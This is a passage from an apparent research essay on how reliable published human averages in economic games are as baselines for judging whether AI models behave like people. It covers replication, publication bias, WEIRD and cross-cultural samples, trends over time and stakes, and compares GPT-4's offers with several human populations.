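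Students again offered exactly half more often than any other amount, with smaller spikes at other multiples of ten. Responders again accepted higher offers more often. Their acceptance rate jumped at exactly 50%, by 16 percentage points in one-shot games and 26 points in repeated ones. They also responded faster to an equal split, taking an average of 7.1 seconds in one-shot games, compared with 10.7 seconds for an offer of 49%. The jump in acceptance occurred in every country, but it is a newer finding than the spike in offers. An earlier four-country experiment by Roth and colleagues found a similar overall pattern but a jump of only 4.5 points.

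The average offer is less clear, because the paper gives two figures for different groups of students. The first, 40.04%, is the baseline for introductory economics courses in a regression that estimates how offers vary with the type of course and the settings of the game. Offers were more than 5 percentage points lower in game theory and political economy courses, and 2 to 3 points lower in experimental economics, management and finance. The second figure, about 35%, is an average across ten regions (six countries and four parts of the United States). It combines all these courses and includes only first-round offers under the default settings.

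The figure for introductory students is almost identical to the 40.4% in the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues. However, the regional average from the same platform is 5 points lower, so the match does not precisely confirm the anchor. The human average can therefore shift by as much as SILICA's entire margin for ultimatum offers, depending on which courses use the software. Lin and colleagues could not tell whether studying game theory makes people offer less or whether people who offer less choose to study it.

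Average offers also differed between regions. Students in Spain offered between 25% and 30%, while those in Canada and in the southern and western United States offered 36% to 37%. The I² across the ten regions was 86.6%, but part of this variation came from the type of course rather than from culture. All the Spanish data came from game theory classes, and when Lin and colleagues left out game theory classes everywhere, I² fell to 57%, with a wide confidence interval from 10% to 80%. Some regional differences probably remain. Acceptance rates varied less, and no region's rate was significantly different from the average.

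### Which anchors does replication support?

Some more recent large projects in economics have checked published calculations instead of repeating experiments. In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, Brodeur, Mikola and Cook (2024) and many other researchers re-examined 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. They fully reproduced the calculations in over 85% of cases and found coding errors in about 25% of the studies. Brodeur also published *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* in *Nature* in 2026. These checks catch mistakes, but a correctly calculated average can still be far from what the next laboratory would find.

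The best-supported baselines are therefore features of a distribution that appear wherever people play the game, such as the spike in ultimatum game offers at half the money. A benchmark can reasonably require an AI that stands in for a population to reproduce that spike.

The direction of a treatment effect is also a fairly safe baseline if the original evidence was strong, but its published size is not. Judging by the 2018 project, even an effect that replicates is likely to be only about three-quarters as large as first reported, so an AI that responded exactly as people do would seem to respond too weakly. Benchmarks like HumanStudy-Bench, which take effect sizes from the original experiments, would be better if they used the replication's estimate wherever one exists.

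Exact levels of giving hold up least well when experiments are repeated. Replications confirm that people contribute a substantial share in public goods games and offer well above the minimum in ultimatum games, so an AI that gave nothing would clearly differ from them. But students following the same script contributed an average of 47% in one laboratory and 83% in another, so there are no grounds for treating an AI's contribution of 50% as more human than one of 60%.

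## Does selective publication distort the human numbers?

Publication bias is the distortion that arises when some results are more likely to be published than others. A published effect may shrink when the study is repeated because the original was one of several attempts and only the successful one reached a journal. This may be one reason why effects shrank in the replications by Camerer and colleagues.

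Journals do some of the selecting, but researchers do much of it by choosing what to submit. *Is there evidence of publication biases in JDM research?* (Renkewitz, Fuchs and Fiedler, 2011) describes a survey of studies that one American psychology department approved between 1986 and 1988. About half of the studies with significant results were eventually published. Researchers submitted only 4% of the studies without significant results to a journal.

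### How selection inflates an effect

Suppose a treatment raises giving by 0.2 standard deviations (d = 0.2), and many teams test it with 50 people in each condition. The standard error of each team's estimate is about √(2/50) = 0.2. To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, or about 0.39. A team that measured the effect with perfect accuracy would therefore get a non-significant result. If journals accept only significant positive results, the only teams that can publish are those whose estimate came out at almost twice the truth or more, which is 17% of them. Their average is

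average published effect = 0.2 + 0.2 × φ(0.96) / (1 − Φ(0.96)) ≈ 0.50

Here 0.96 is the number of standard errors between the true effect and the threshold, φ is the height of the normal curve at that point, and 1 − Φ is the area under the curve beyond that point. The average published effect is two and a half times the true effect.

| True effect (d) | People per condition | Share of experiments published | Average published effect |
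|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2.5% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 71% | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 89% | 0.21 |

With 50 people per condition, the published average is almost the same whether the treatment does nothing or has an effect of 0.2. Large samples nearly eliminate the problem because most estimates are then significant. Selection is also rarely this strict. If one in ten of the other results were also published, the average in the second row would be 0.38.

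### Why levels are less exposed

A preference for significant results has less effect on an average level, such as the share given in the dictator game. Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2021), in *Are women more generous than men?*, collected the individual decisions from 53 papers on the game. When the recipient was another person, the share given had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. If 50 dictators give 28% on average, the standard error is therefore 3.5 points, and the average is eight standard errors above zero. Practically every experiment like this would find giving significantly above zero, so selecting for significance would exclude almost none of them.

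Most researchers want to know whether some change to the game affects how much people give, and the amount given in the control condition is a by-product. Engel makes use of this in his meta-analysis of dictator games, because in most experiments the researchers had to fix features of the game that they did not intend to test.

Selecting studies by the difference between conditions does distort the control averages somewhat. Suppose dictators truly give 28% in the control condition and 33% with the treatment, a difference of 5 points or 0.2 standard deviations. With 50 people per condition and only significant increases published, the average published difference is 12.5 points. The extra 7.5 points come equally from control groups that happened to give less than the true average and treatment groups that happened to give more, so the published averages are about 24% and 37%. A meta-analysis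 of only the control conditions would therefore underestimate giving by almost 4 points. But if other researchers are testing treatments that reduce giving, their published control averages will be too high, and the errors will partly cancel.

### Published and unpublished effects

Renkewitz and colleagues re-examined a meta-analysis by Balliet, Parks and Joireman on social value orientation, a measure of how people prefer to divide money between themselves and others. Balliet and colleagues tested whether "prosocial" people, who prefer to maximise the joint payoff, cooperate more than "proself" people in the prisoner's dilemma, public goods games and similar experiments. Their meta-analysis includes 8,815 participants from 61 published and 21 unpublished studies.

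The average correlation was 0.35 in the published studies and 0.21 in the unpublished ones. About half of the unpublished results were non-significant, while no published result had a p-value above 0.10. Small studies also tended to find larger effects, as you would expect if small studies with weak results were missing. Researchers check for this with a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its precision and should be roughly symmetrical. Small studies can also find larger effects for innocent reasons, for example if researchers recruit fewer people when they expect a large effect. But that would not explain why non-significant results were missing only from the published studies.

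Balliet and colleagues estimated an overall correlation of 0.30, including the unpublished studies. Renkewitz and colleagues tried several corrections, the most severe of which reduced it to 0.16. Prosocial people probably do cooperate more, since all but one of the unpublished effects were also positive. However, the most severe correction lowers the share of variation in cooperation that the correlation explains from 9% to less than 3%.

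The evidence is weaker for the difference between men and women in the dictator game. Engel used published coefficients and found that women gave 5.8 percentage points more. Researchers who find no gender difference may not report the coefficient, so Bilén and colleagues asked for the raw data instead. They could then include experiments in which researchers had recorded gender but never published an analysis of it. Among 15,016 people, women gave 4 percentage points more.

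The drop from 5.8 to 4 is consistent with selective reporting, but the two meta-analyses also cover different experiments. The gap is 2.3 points when the money goes to another person and 10.9 when it goes to a charity, so a different mix of recipients could change the average by as much as the drop. Bilén and colleagues call the two estimates similar. They found no sign of publication bias in their funnel plots, and papers with gender in the title did not report a larger gap than the others.

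Still, selective publication could distort the estimates in this literature a lot. The typical paper on giving to another person had 130 participants and only a 9% chance of detecting a gender gap of 2.3 points. At that size, an observed gap has to be about 8 points to be significant. A benchmark that took its gender effect from one significant study of typical size would therefore use a number at least three times too large.

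Both are differences between groups of people, not effects of a treatment an experimenter assigned. But the arithmetic is the same, because a researcher can leave a non-significant difference unpublished in either case.

However, researchers don't always prefer significant results. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, found no sign of publication bias in experiments on whether larger sums change people's offers. They point out that early researchers welcomed a null result because it suggested that cheap experiments were good enough.

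### Published and unpublished levels

If selection has little influence on levels, published and unpublished studies should have similar averages. *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2022) compares the two for games in which players can destroy one another's earnings without gaining anything themselves. Of its 93 studies, 29 were unpublished. In "money burning" games, by far the largest group, players chose to destroy money in 27% of decisions in both published and unpublished studies. Karakostas and colleagues found a bias only in the vendetta game, in which two players take turns stealing from each other. That result comes from three papers, and the unpublished one also worded its instructions differently.

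The comparison is reassuring, but experiments that nobody wrote up are missing from both groups. An unpublished study in a meta-analysis is usually a working paper that somebody shared and may still hope to publish.

The best evidence on cooperation is a funnel test of 660 average cooperation rates from American studies, in Yuan and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* Larger studies found more cooperation, by roughly 1 percentage point for every 100 additional participants, but this could be chance (p = 0.08). If small studies with low cooperation had gone unpublished, larger studies should have found less cooperation than small ones.

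The dictator game provides another check. In Bilén and colleagues' raw data, people gave 28.2% on average when the recipient was another person, compared with 28.3% in Engel's meta-analysis. The close agreement is partly luck, because the two averages don't cover exactly the same versions of the game. But the same change of method that lowered the gender gap by almost a third hardly changed the average amount given.

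Levels are more vulnerable when they are parameters of a model that can be tested against zero. A common model of fairness, by Fehr and Schmidt, describes a player's satisfaction as

U = own payoff − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which the player is ahead)

A purely selfish player has α = β = 0, so researchers can test whether an estimate differs significantly from selfishness. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a jump in the number of estimates at the significance threshold, as well as lopsided funnel plots. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average α from 0.47 to 0.34 but raised the average β from 0.33 to 0.40. Nunnari and Pozzi saw no compelling evidence of bias overall, partly because some of the missing values would imply implausible preferences.

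The correction to α would matter for a benchmark that used the model to predict rejections in the ultimatum game. A responder who accepts a share s of the pie ends up behind the proposer by 1 − 2s, and so is better off rejecting if s is less than α / (1 + 2α). The minimum acceptable offer is therefore 24% of the pie with the uncorrected α and 20% with the corrected one.

A clearer case comes from outside these games. Elminejad and Havranek conclude that publication bias typically inflates published estimates of risk aversion, another parameter of preferences.

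### How the choice of design can distort a level

A researcher can also influence a level before the experiment begins. Suppose someone wants to test whether anonymity reduces contributions to a public good. In a small pilot, people contribute only 8% even without anonymity, which leaves almost no room for a reduction. The researcher sensibly changes the game, perhaps by raising the return on contributions, until people contribute around half, then runs the main experiment and publishes it without mentioning the pilot.

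If many researchers try several games and publish one with a result near the middle of the range, the average across published games will be closer to the middle than the average across all the games they tried. This isn't improper, and each published result is correct for its own game. Copying designs that are known to produce a lot of giving could also distort the average. Funnel tests would not detect either distortion, because the choice of design can affect large studies as much as small ones.

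We don't know how often this happens. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, suggest that researchers who care about a phenomenon use pilots and intuition to adapt their materials to their participants. They discuss effects in psychology, but the same habit would influence the levels of behaviour measured in economic games.

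### Why pooling many studies doesn't solve the problem

Averaging reduces random error because estimates that are too high offset those that are too low, which can't happen if the low ones are missing. In the example with a true effect of 0.2 and 50 people per condition, a standard meta-analysis of 30 published studies would give an estimate of about 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.57 that excludes the true effect. Its I², which measures how much the studies disagree beyond chance, would probably be zero, because excluding the low estimates makes the remaining ones look unusually consistent.

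*Comparing Meta-Analyses and Pre-Registered Multiple Labs Replication Projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) examined 15 topics in psychology that had both a meta-analysis and a large replication across many laboratories, including the effect of time pressure on cooperation. The replications were published whatever their results, so selective publication could not have inflated their effects. On average, the effects in the meta-analyses were about three times as large as those in the replications.

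Lewis and colleagues reanalysed the data and doubt that publication bias explains the whole difference between the meta-analyses and the replications. Assuming the worst case of publication bias, they excluded every significant result in the expected direction and pooled the remaining studies. For the 13 topics where this was possible and the meta-analysis had the larger estimate, the average meta-analytic effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17. The meta-analytic estimate was still larger than the replication estimate for eight of the 13.

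The rest of the difference could be due to how the experiments were run. One topic was whether imagining a friendly conversation with a member of another group makes people more willing to meet one. The original study asked non-Muslim British students to imagine talking to a British Muslim. Later studies chose groups that suited the local context, but 34 of the replication's 35 laboratories, which were spread across nine countries, used Muslims as the other group. The true effect may have been smaller there. On the other hand, the worst-case calculation assumes that researchers select results only by significance and report them as they found them. If some adjusted their analyses to get larger effects, publication practices could explain more of the difference than Lewis and colleagues allow.

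Topics with larger effects in the meta-analyses also tended to have larger effects in the replications (r = 0.72), so the meta-analyses are still useful for identifying which effects are large. They are less reliable for estimating the size of those effects.

### Can statistics undo the selection?

Andrews and Kasy propose a two-step correction in *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (working paper 2017, final version 2019). They first estimate how much less likely a non-significant result is to be published than a significant one, then calculate which true effect would typically produce the published result.

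Replications offer one way to estimate how much less likely non-significant results are to be published. If the original experiment and the replication are equally large and there is no selection, each is equally likely to get the larger estimate. Pairs in which only the original was significant should then be as common as pairs in which only the replication was. If there are 30 pairs of the first kind and three of the second, non-significant results are a tenth as likely to be published as significant ones. Where no replications exist, Andrews and Kasy compare small studies with large ones. Without selection, the results of small studies should look like those of large studies with more noise added.

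They applied both methods to the 18 economics experiments that Camerer and colleagues had repeated. They estimated that non-significant results were only 2.9% as likely to appear as significant ones using the first method, and 3.8% using the second. Journals' choices don't explain all of this gap, because Camerer and colleagues deliberately chose a significant result from each paper.

The earlier experiment, with a true effect of 0.2 and 50 people per condition, illustrates the second step. If non-significant results are 2.9% as likely to be published as significant ones, the median published estimate is 0.46. The method therefore corrects a published estimate of 0.46 to 0.20. The 95% confidence interval changes from 0.07 to 0.85 to roughly −0.10 to 0.80, so the effect is no longer significant. Many of the real experiments also lost significance. Only two of the 18 original intervals included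 zero, but 12 of the corrected ones did.

For an effect that nobody has repeated, the corrected estimate would be a better baseline than the published one. But an interval from −0.10 to 0.80 is so wide that almost any AI's result would be consistent with it. The strength of the selection is also uncertain because it is estimated from only 18 experiments. The version of the correction that doesn't use replications assumes that large and small studies measure equally large effects, so it can go wrong if researchers recruit more people when they expect a small effect.

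Another difficulty is p-hacking, which means adjusting a study or its analysis to make the result significant. Andrews and Kasy's method can handle researchers who run several independent experiments and submit only the significant ones. It has more trouble with small adjustments, such as dropping a few outliers to push a result over the threshold. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) shows that such adjustments can reduce the bias in the published average when selection is strong. In the example above, a researcher who raises an estimate from 0.36 to 0.40 adds a result well below the published average of 0.50, which lowers that average. Cai and colleagues estimate that p-hacking may have offset up to 54% of the bias in research on nudges (small changes in how choices are presented), but increased it by 27% in research on whether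 development aid promotes growth. It is therefore hard to know in advance whether a correction that ignores p-hacking will be too strong or too weak.

The method can't correct for bias in levels, such as the 28% given on average in the dictator game. It is designed to detect results that are missing because they were not significantly different from zero, and average giving is nearly always significantly above zero. The only way to find out whether researchers have favoured designs that produce a certain amount of giving is to run experiments with designs chosen for other reasons.

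## Whose behaviour do the averages describe?

An average can be free of publication bias and still describe only the people who took part. In most of the experiments behind the anchors, those people were university students in rich countries.

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, gave this problem its usual name, WEIRD, which stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They cite a survey of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, home to 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. They write that experimental economics is not much more diverse.

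Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan say researchers could reasonably generalise from a narrow sample if there were good evidence that the behaviour hardly varies from place to place, or if the sample lay near the middle of the human range, so that its average was at least roughly right. They argue that WEIRD samples often meet neither condition, and that fairness and cooperation are among the clearest cases.

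One of their examples is an evolutionary model of the ultimatum game by Nowak, Page and Sigmund. The model produced the offers and rejections typical of students only if players knew how their partners had behaved in earlier rounds. Nowak and colleagues concluded that humans had evolved a sense of fairness because reputation mattered. But the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, make lower offers and don't reject them, much as the model had predicted for players without that knowledge. Theorists who had only Tsimane data would have seen no need to add reputation to the model.

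### Ultimatum offers in fifteen small-scale societies

In 1996, Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who farm small forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered an average of 26% of the money, and their most common offer was 15%. Graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who followed the same procedure, offered 48% on average and most often half.

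To find out whether the Machiguenga were an exception, twelve field researchers ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies, including the Machiguenga. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) summarises their results, and *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) gives a fuller account. The societies are spread over twelve countries and live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming. 564 pairs took part, and each person played once, with an anonymous partner, for stakes worth at least a day's local wages.

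Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the pie, among the Machiguenga and the Quichua of Ecuador, to 58% in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling community. Responders differed just as much:

| Group | Country | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma | Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
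| Tsimane | Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza | Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga | Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua | Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 |

The Aché had little reason to reject offers, because most were close to half. About half of the offers the Tsimane and Quichua received were 30% or less, which gave them reason to reject, at least by students' standards, but they accepted every one.

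The Au and Gnau rejected offers above half about as often as offers below it. Henrich and colleagues suggest that this reflects local customs of gift-giving. Accepting a gift creates a strong obligation to repay it, perhaps at an inconvenient time, and places the recipient below the giver until then, so people often refuse very large gifts. A single minimum acceptable offer cannot describe such a responder, who might accept 40% and refuse 60%.

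This behaviour is fairly common. In a follow-up project, people in almost half of the societies became more willing to reject offers as these rose further above an even split. According to Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, researchers have since found the same pattern in Russia and China and, more weakly, among adults outside universities in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands. They have not found it among students.

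The public goods game also produced different distributions. Students at the University of Michigan tended towards the extremes, with 33% contributing nothing and 26% contributing everything. The Machiguenga, who played the same version, contributed 22% on average, and none contributed everything. The Tsimane averaged 54%, well within the 40% to 60% that is usual for students, but most of them chose an amount in the middle. Only 5% gave nothing and 1.5% gave everything. An AI that matched the student distribution might therefore match the Tsimane average, but it would match their distribution poorly.

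### Why do societies differ?

Some of the variation may come from how the researchers ran the games. One researcher explained the rules to the Aché by comparing the game to sharing out the fat of a hunted animal. In Lamalera, players divided packs of cigarettes instead of cash, because playing for cash would have looked like gambling. Henrich and colleagues admit they can't rule out that such details affected the results.

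However, large differences also appeared when the researcher and the procedure stayed the same. In one part of Ecuador, Achuar and Quichua people live together and often intermarry. The researcher paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same risk of rejection. The Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua 25%.

Henrich and colleagues proposed that people who regularly trade with strangers, or who depend on cooperation to make a living, learn norms that carry over into the game. To test this, the field researchers ranked the societies. They stood in a line, compared the group they had studied with those of their neighbours, and swapped places until nobody needed to move. One ranking measured how much a society's economy depends on cooperation beyond close family. Another measured market trade, which they averaged with rankings of settlement size and political complexity to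 form an index of market integration. The best-fitting equation was

average offer (%) = 26.1 + 2.1 × cooperation rank + 1.2 × market integration

The Machiguenga, whose families are largely self-sufficient, have a cooperation rank of 1 and a market integration of 4.5, so the equation predicts 34%. Lamalera, where crews hunt whales together, has a cooperation rank of 7 and a market integration of 9, so the equation predicts 52%. The actual averages were 26% and 58%, so the equation predicts the order correctly but understates the difference. The two measures account for 47% of the variation between the societies' averages.

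That is a lot for two variables, but the rankings were subjective and covered only fifteen societies. If trade teaches people to be fair, people who trade more should also make higher offers than their neighbours, but in most of the societies that Henrich and colleagues could check, they didn't. In six of seven groups, for example, people who worked for wages offered no more than others. The causation may also run the other way, with fairness making trade easier. The follow-up project strengthened the case somewhat, because market integration again predicted higher offers, as did belonging to a world religion.

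A person's society only weakly predicted their offer. Most of the variation in individual offers was among people from the same society, and differences between societies accounted for only about 12%.

### Can treatment effects differ between populations too?

Differences in average behaviour between populations would matter less if people everywhere reacted in the same way to a change in the game. Researchers could then test an AI only on treatment effects, regardless of who supplied the human data.

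In 2002, Fehr and Gächter published "Altruistic Punishment in Humans", a public goods experiment with students in Zurich. In the ordinary game, contributions declined, as they usually do. When players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, they punished people who contributed little, and contributions rose.

In 2008, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter published comparable experiments with students in sixteen cities. The groups played ten rounds, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 before dividing them equally. According to Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, students in the United States, Britain, Australia and China behaved much like those in Zurich. But in about half of the samples, many players also punished people who had contributed more than they had, which cancelled out the increase in cooperation that punishment had produced in Zurich. The results were closely related to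 a country's wealth, the strength of its legal and political institutions and its norms of civic cooperation.

All the players were undergraduates, so differences in education can't explain much of the variation between cities. An AI that contributed more once punishment became possible would match students in Zurich, and one that didn't would match students in some of the other cities.

Another treatment effect, the difference between ultimatum and dictator offers, has the same direction in most places but not the same size. *Social preferences across different populations* combines 96 average offers from ultimatum games and 144 from dictator games, in about 30 countries each. It relates them to an index of economic development based on income per person, poverty and the United Nations' measure of human development. For otherwise typical experiments, the regression predicts:

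| Country | Ultimatum offer | Dictator giving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least developed | 42.5% | 36.5% | 6.0 points |
| Most developed | 38.3% | 20.6% | 17.7 points |

Nearly all of the change comes from the dictator game. The 6-point difference in the least developed country is not statistically significant, while the 17.7-point difference clearly is. Two other measures of development, the share of people with a bank account and the ease of doing business, showed the same pattern.

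Some of this may reflect who took part and where, because experiments in richer countries more often took place in university laboratories, and all but one of the laboratory experiments used students. At the same level of development, people gave about 6 points less in laboratory dictator games than in other dictator games, and offered about 3 points more in laboratory ultimatum games than in other ultimatum games. After controlling for the laboratory setting, the estimated effect of development on dictator giving fell by nearly half but remained significant, and the effect on ultimatum offers disappeared.

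The researchers ran both games in three small-scale societies, which allows a cleaner comparison. The Orma offered 44% in the ultimatum game and gave 31% in the dictator game, while the Hadza offered 33% and gave 20%, a difference of 13 points in both societies. The Tsimane offered 37% and gave 32%, a difference of only 5 points.

Liu and colleagues test the hypothesis that ultimatum offers exceed dictator offers. The direction of this difference holds up fairly well across populations, but its size varies. An AI whose ultimatum offers were 5 points higher than its dictator offers would match the Tsimane, but would seem to show little of the effect if the human baseline came from American students.

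### Students are not typical even of their own countries

According to Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, American adults outside universities are more generous than students. In the dictator game, adults in Missouri gave 47% of the money on average, with no difference between urban and rural residents, while first-year undergraduates gave 32%. Students also tend to be the least generous group in trust, ultimatum and public goods games. Age may be part of the reason, since offers in such games keep rising until people are about 24.

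The usual benchmark of 28% for dictator giving is therefore a poor description of Americans in general. It also fits poorly with the claim that WEIRD people are at the extreme of the human range. In the follow-up to the fifteen-society study, American adults did give more in the dictator game than any other group, and nearly twice as much as the Hadza and Tsimane. But that result depends heavily on one American sample. Students, who supply most of the published data, give amounts much closer to those of the Orma and Tsimane.

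Students also react differently to some treatments. Preventing the experimenter from finding out how much each dictator gave affects giving much more among students than among other adults. Some experiments with non-student adults outside the United States have found no effect.

The difference between students and other adults may not extend to every game. In Yuan and colleagues' meta-analysis of American prisoner's dilemma and public goods games (*Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*), students cooperated about 2 percentage points more than others, a difference that could easily be chance. Students made up 93% of the 63,342 participants, and only 34 of the 660 cooperation rates came from other people. The data are consistent with students cooperating anywhere from about 5 points less than others to 8 points more. This range makes a 15-point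 gap like the one in the dictator game unlikely, but it doesn't show that students are typical.

### A global baseline that is mostly American

The classroom data that Mei and colleagues used for their Turing test cover 59 countries and far more people than any laboratory could recruit. But the players were mostly university and high school students, and some countries contributed far more than others.

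| Country | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8,687 | 57% |
| Canada | 1,472 | 10% |
| Poland | 1,209 | 8% |
| China | 577 | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 243 | 2% |
| All others | 3,048 | 20% |

Mei and colleagues report 15,236 sessions, held between 2015 and 2023. No African or South Asian country is among the 20 with the most sessions, which they list individually. The other 39 countries together account for less than 10% of sessions.

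One way to measure the real diversity of such a sample is to draw two sessions at random and ask how likely they are to come from the same country. This probability is the sum of the squared shares:

0.57² + 0.10² + 0.08² + … ≈ 0.34

If all 59 countries had contributed equally, the probability would be 1/59, or less than 0.02. At 0.34, the data are by this measure about as diverse as data drawn equally from three countries.

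The mix of countries affects the scores because average offers on this platform differ between regions. A choice common in the United States counts as common among humans, but one common only in Guatemala, which has 141 sessions, barely counts. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that their players are students and recommend comparing AI with a broader population.

The data are still useful. If a company wants an AI to stand in for North American students, a large sample of those students is the right human baseline. But the AI's score against that baseline doesn't measure how human it is in general.

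### Has behaviour changed over time?

Many of the published averages are old. The dictator experiments in Engel's meta-analysis, for example, date from 2010 or earlier. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan suspect that today's Americans differ psychologically from those of 50 or 100 years ago, partly because they have become more individualistic.

Yuan and colleagues combined 511 American experimental studies conducted between 1956 and 2017 and found a small increase in cooperation. The log-odds of cooperating rose by 0.006 a year. If about half of people cooperate, that is about 1.5 percentage points a decade, or 9 points over the whole period, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3 to 14 points.

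Later studies also used public goods games more often, and fewer of their participants were men. Yuan and colleagues still found the increase after accounting for such changes. Its timing is less certain. In one version of the analysis, the increase came before 1999, with no clear change afterwards, while a more flexible version found no significant change in any single period.

The year of the study explains only about 2% of the variation in cooperation rates. An anchor 20 years out of date might be wrong by about 3 points, which is small compared with the differences between laboratories running the same experiment. But these studies are all American and don't include the ultimatum or dictator game, so we can't use them to judge whether averages in those games have been as stable.

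### Which patterns appear everywhere?

A defender of the published averages could fairly reply that the similarities between populations are as striking as the differences. Students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta all played the ultimatum game in much the same way. None of the fifteen small-scale societies fit the selfish prediction, and proposers did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any of them. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan themselves expect people everywhere to share much of their psychology, but they argue that researchers can't tell which parts are universal if they study only WEIRD people.

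The 40% anchor for ultimatum offers is closer than one might expect to the average offer across the fifteen societies, which is 39% if each society counts equally. But this agreement is probably not independent evidence. The 75 results behind the anchor range from 26% to 58%, the same range that Henrich and colleagues report, which suggests that the meta-analysis already includes many of these societies.

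A correct worldwide average can still be wrong for many people. Six of the fifteen societies have an average more than 5 percentage points away from 40%, so they would be outside SILICA's margin for ultimatum offers. The standard deviation of the fifteen averages is about 8 points, although some of that variation is sampling error, since a few groups had only 10 to 20 pairs.

The recurring patterns therefore support a fairly weak test. An AI that always made the smallest possible offer, or that gave nothing in every public goods game, would be unlike any population studied so far. But the patterns don't justify treating an offer of 40% as more human than one of 30% or 48%. They also don't establish a universal rate at which responders reject low offers, since the Tsimane accepted all of them and the Hadza rejected nearly half of those at or below 20%.

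### Which people do language models resemble?

How generous an AI appears can depend heavily on which people it is compared with. GPT-4, which gave half as a dictator, gave about 24 percentage points more than the classroom players in Mei and colleagues' study, who gave 25.7% on average, but only 3 points more than the adults in Missouri. The two human samples differ in more than age and occupation, since most of the classroom players had no real money at stake. Still, no single figure for "human" giving would be close to both.

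UCLA graduate students and the Aché both offered 48% on average in the ultimatum game, so a model that offered 48% would match both equally well. A similar average offer is therefore not enough to conclude that GPT-4 behaves like a Missourian. To find out which population a model resembles, a researcher would need to compare several kinds of behaviour, such as offers, rejections and the distribution of contributions to a public good.

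GPT-4's offers did not differ between the ultimatum and dictator games, which is closer to the pattern predicted for the least developed countries than for the most developed. But GPT-4 doesn't match the least developed countries either, because their predicted dictator giving is only about 36% to 39%, depending on how development is measured.

Researchers can also tell a model whom to imitate. When Mei and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was a mathematician, it usually accepted offers as low as $1 out of $100, but when they told it that it was a legislator, it usually demanded $50. They had no data from real mathematicians or legislators to check whether these responses were realistic.

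HumanStudy-Bench does allow a comparison with human results. On its four studies of strategic behaviour, the ten models that Liu and colleagues tested averaged a Probability Alignment Score of 0.37 when they received no description of a person. Giving them an age, a gender and a background raised the score only to 0.39, and adding a life story lowered it to 0.31. Liu and colleagues also cite Bisbee and colleagues, who found that LLMs were not sensitive enough to differences between populations. A model that has trouble imitating the participants of well-known Western experiments is unlikely to reliably predict how the Tsimane or the Hadza would play.

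## Do the averages survive when real money is at stake?

The foragers, herders and farmers in the fifteen small-scale societies divided sums worth at least a day's local wages, while most of the students in Mei and colleagues' human baseline had no real money to divide. Averages from the two kinds of experiment may therefore differ partly because of the stakes, meaning the real money or other value that depends on a player's choice.

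People may be more generous with imaginary dollars than with real ones. When they play for real money, they may also behave differently with $10 than with a month's income.

### Real and imaginary money

A player in the dictator game who gives away half of an imaginary $10 looks generous without losing any money. This is one reason economists usually pay their participants, whereas psychologists have long trusted people to take unpaid tasks seriously.

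Forsythe and colleagues compared the ultimatum and dictator games in 1994, using both real and hypothetical money. *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, a survey by Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), reports that people split the money more fairly when it was hypothetical. With a real $5, 36% of dictators gave nothing and 21% gave half or more. In the ultimatum game, 65% offered half or more.

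Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, made the same comparison with smaller sums. They recruited 756 people on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to one game, with or without stakes. Everyone received $0.40 for taking part, and players with stakes could earn up to $1 more, depending on the outcome.

| | No stakes | Up to $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offers | 46.1% | 49.7% |
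| Dictator giving | 43.8% | 33.2% |
| Difference | 2.3 points | 16.5 points |

Amir and colleagues found that real money reduced giving in the dictator game by more than 10 percentage points. Offers in the ultimatum game rose slightly, but the increase was on the border of significance, and they concluded that stakes have little effect there. They found no significant effect on contributions to a public good or on the amounts sent and returned in a trust game.

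The bottom row of the table matters for benchmarks that score treatment effects. Unpaid players gave almost the same amount in both games. An AI that gives half in both, as GPT-4 did, shows no treatment effect, which is 16.5 points away from the paid players' effect but only 2.3 points away from the unpaid players'. With about 95 people in each condition, both human effects are imprecise, but the difference between them is probably too large to be chance.

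Stakes also made responders more consistent. Amir and colleagues asked them which offers they would accept, and some accepted a low offer while rejecting a higher one. This was more common when no money was at stake, perhaps because people paid less attention.

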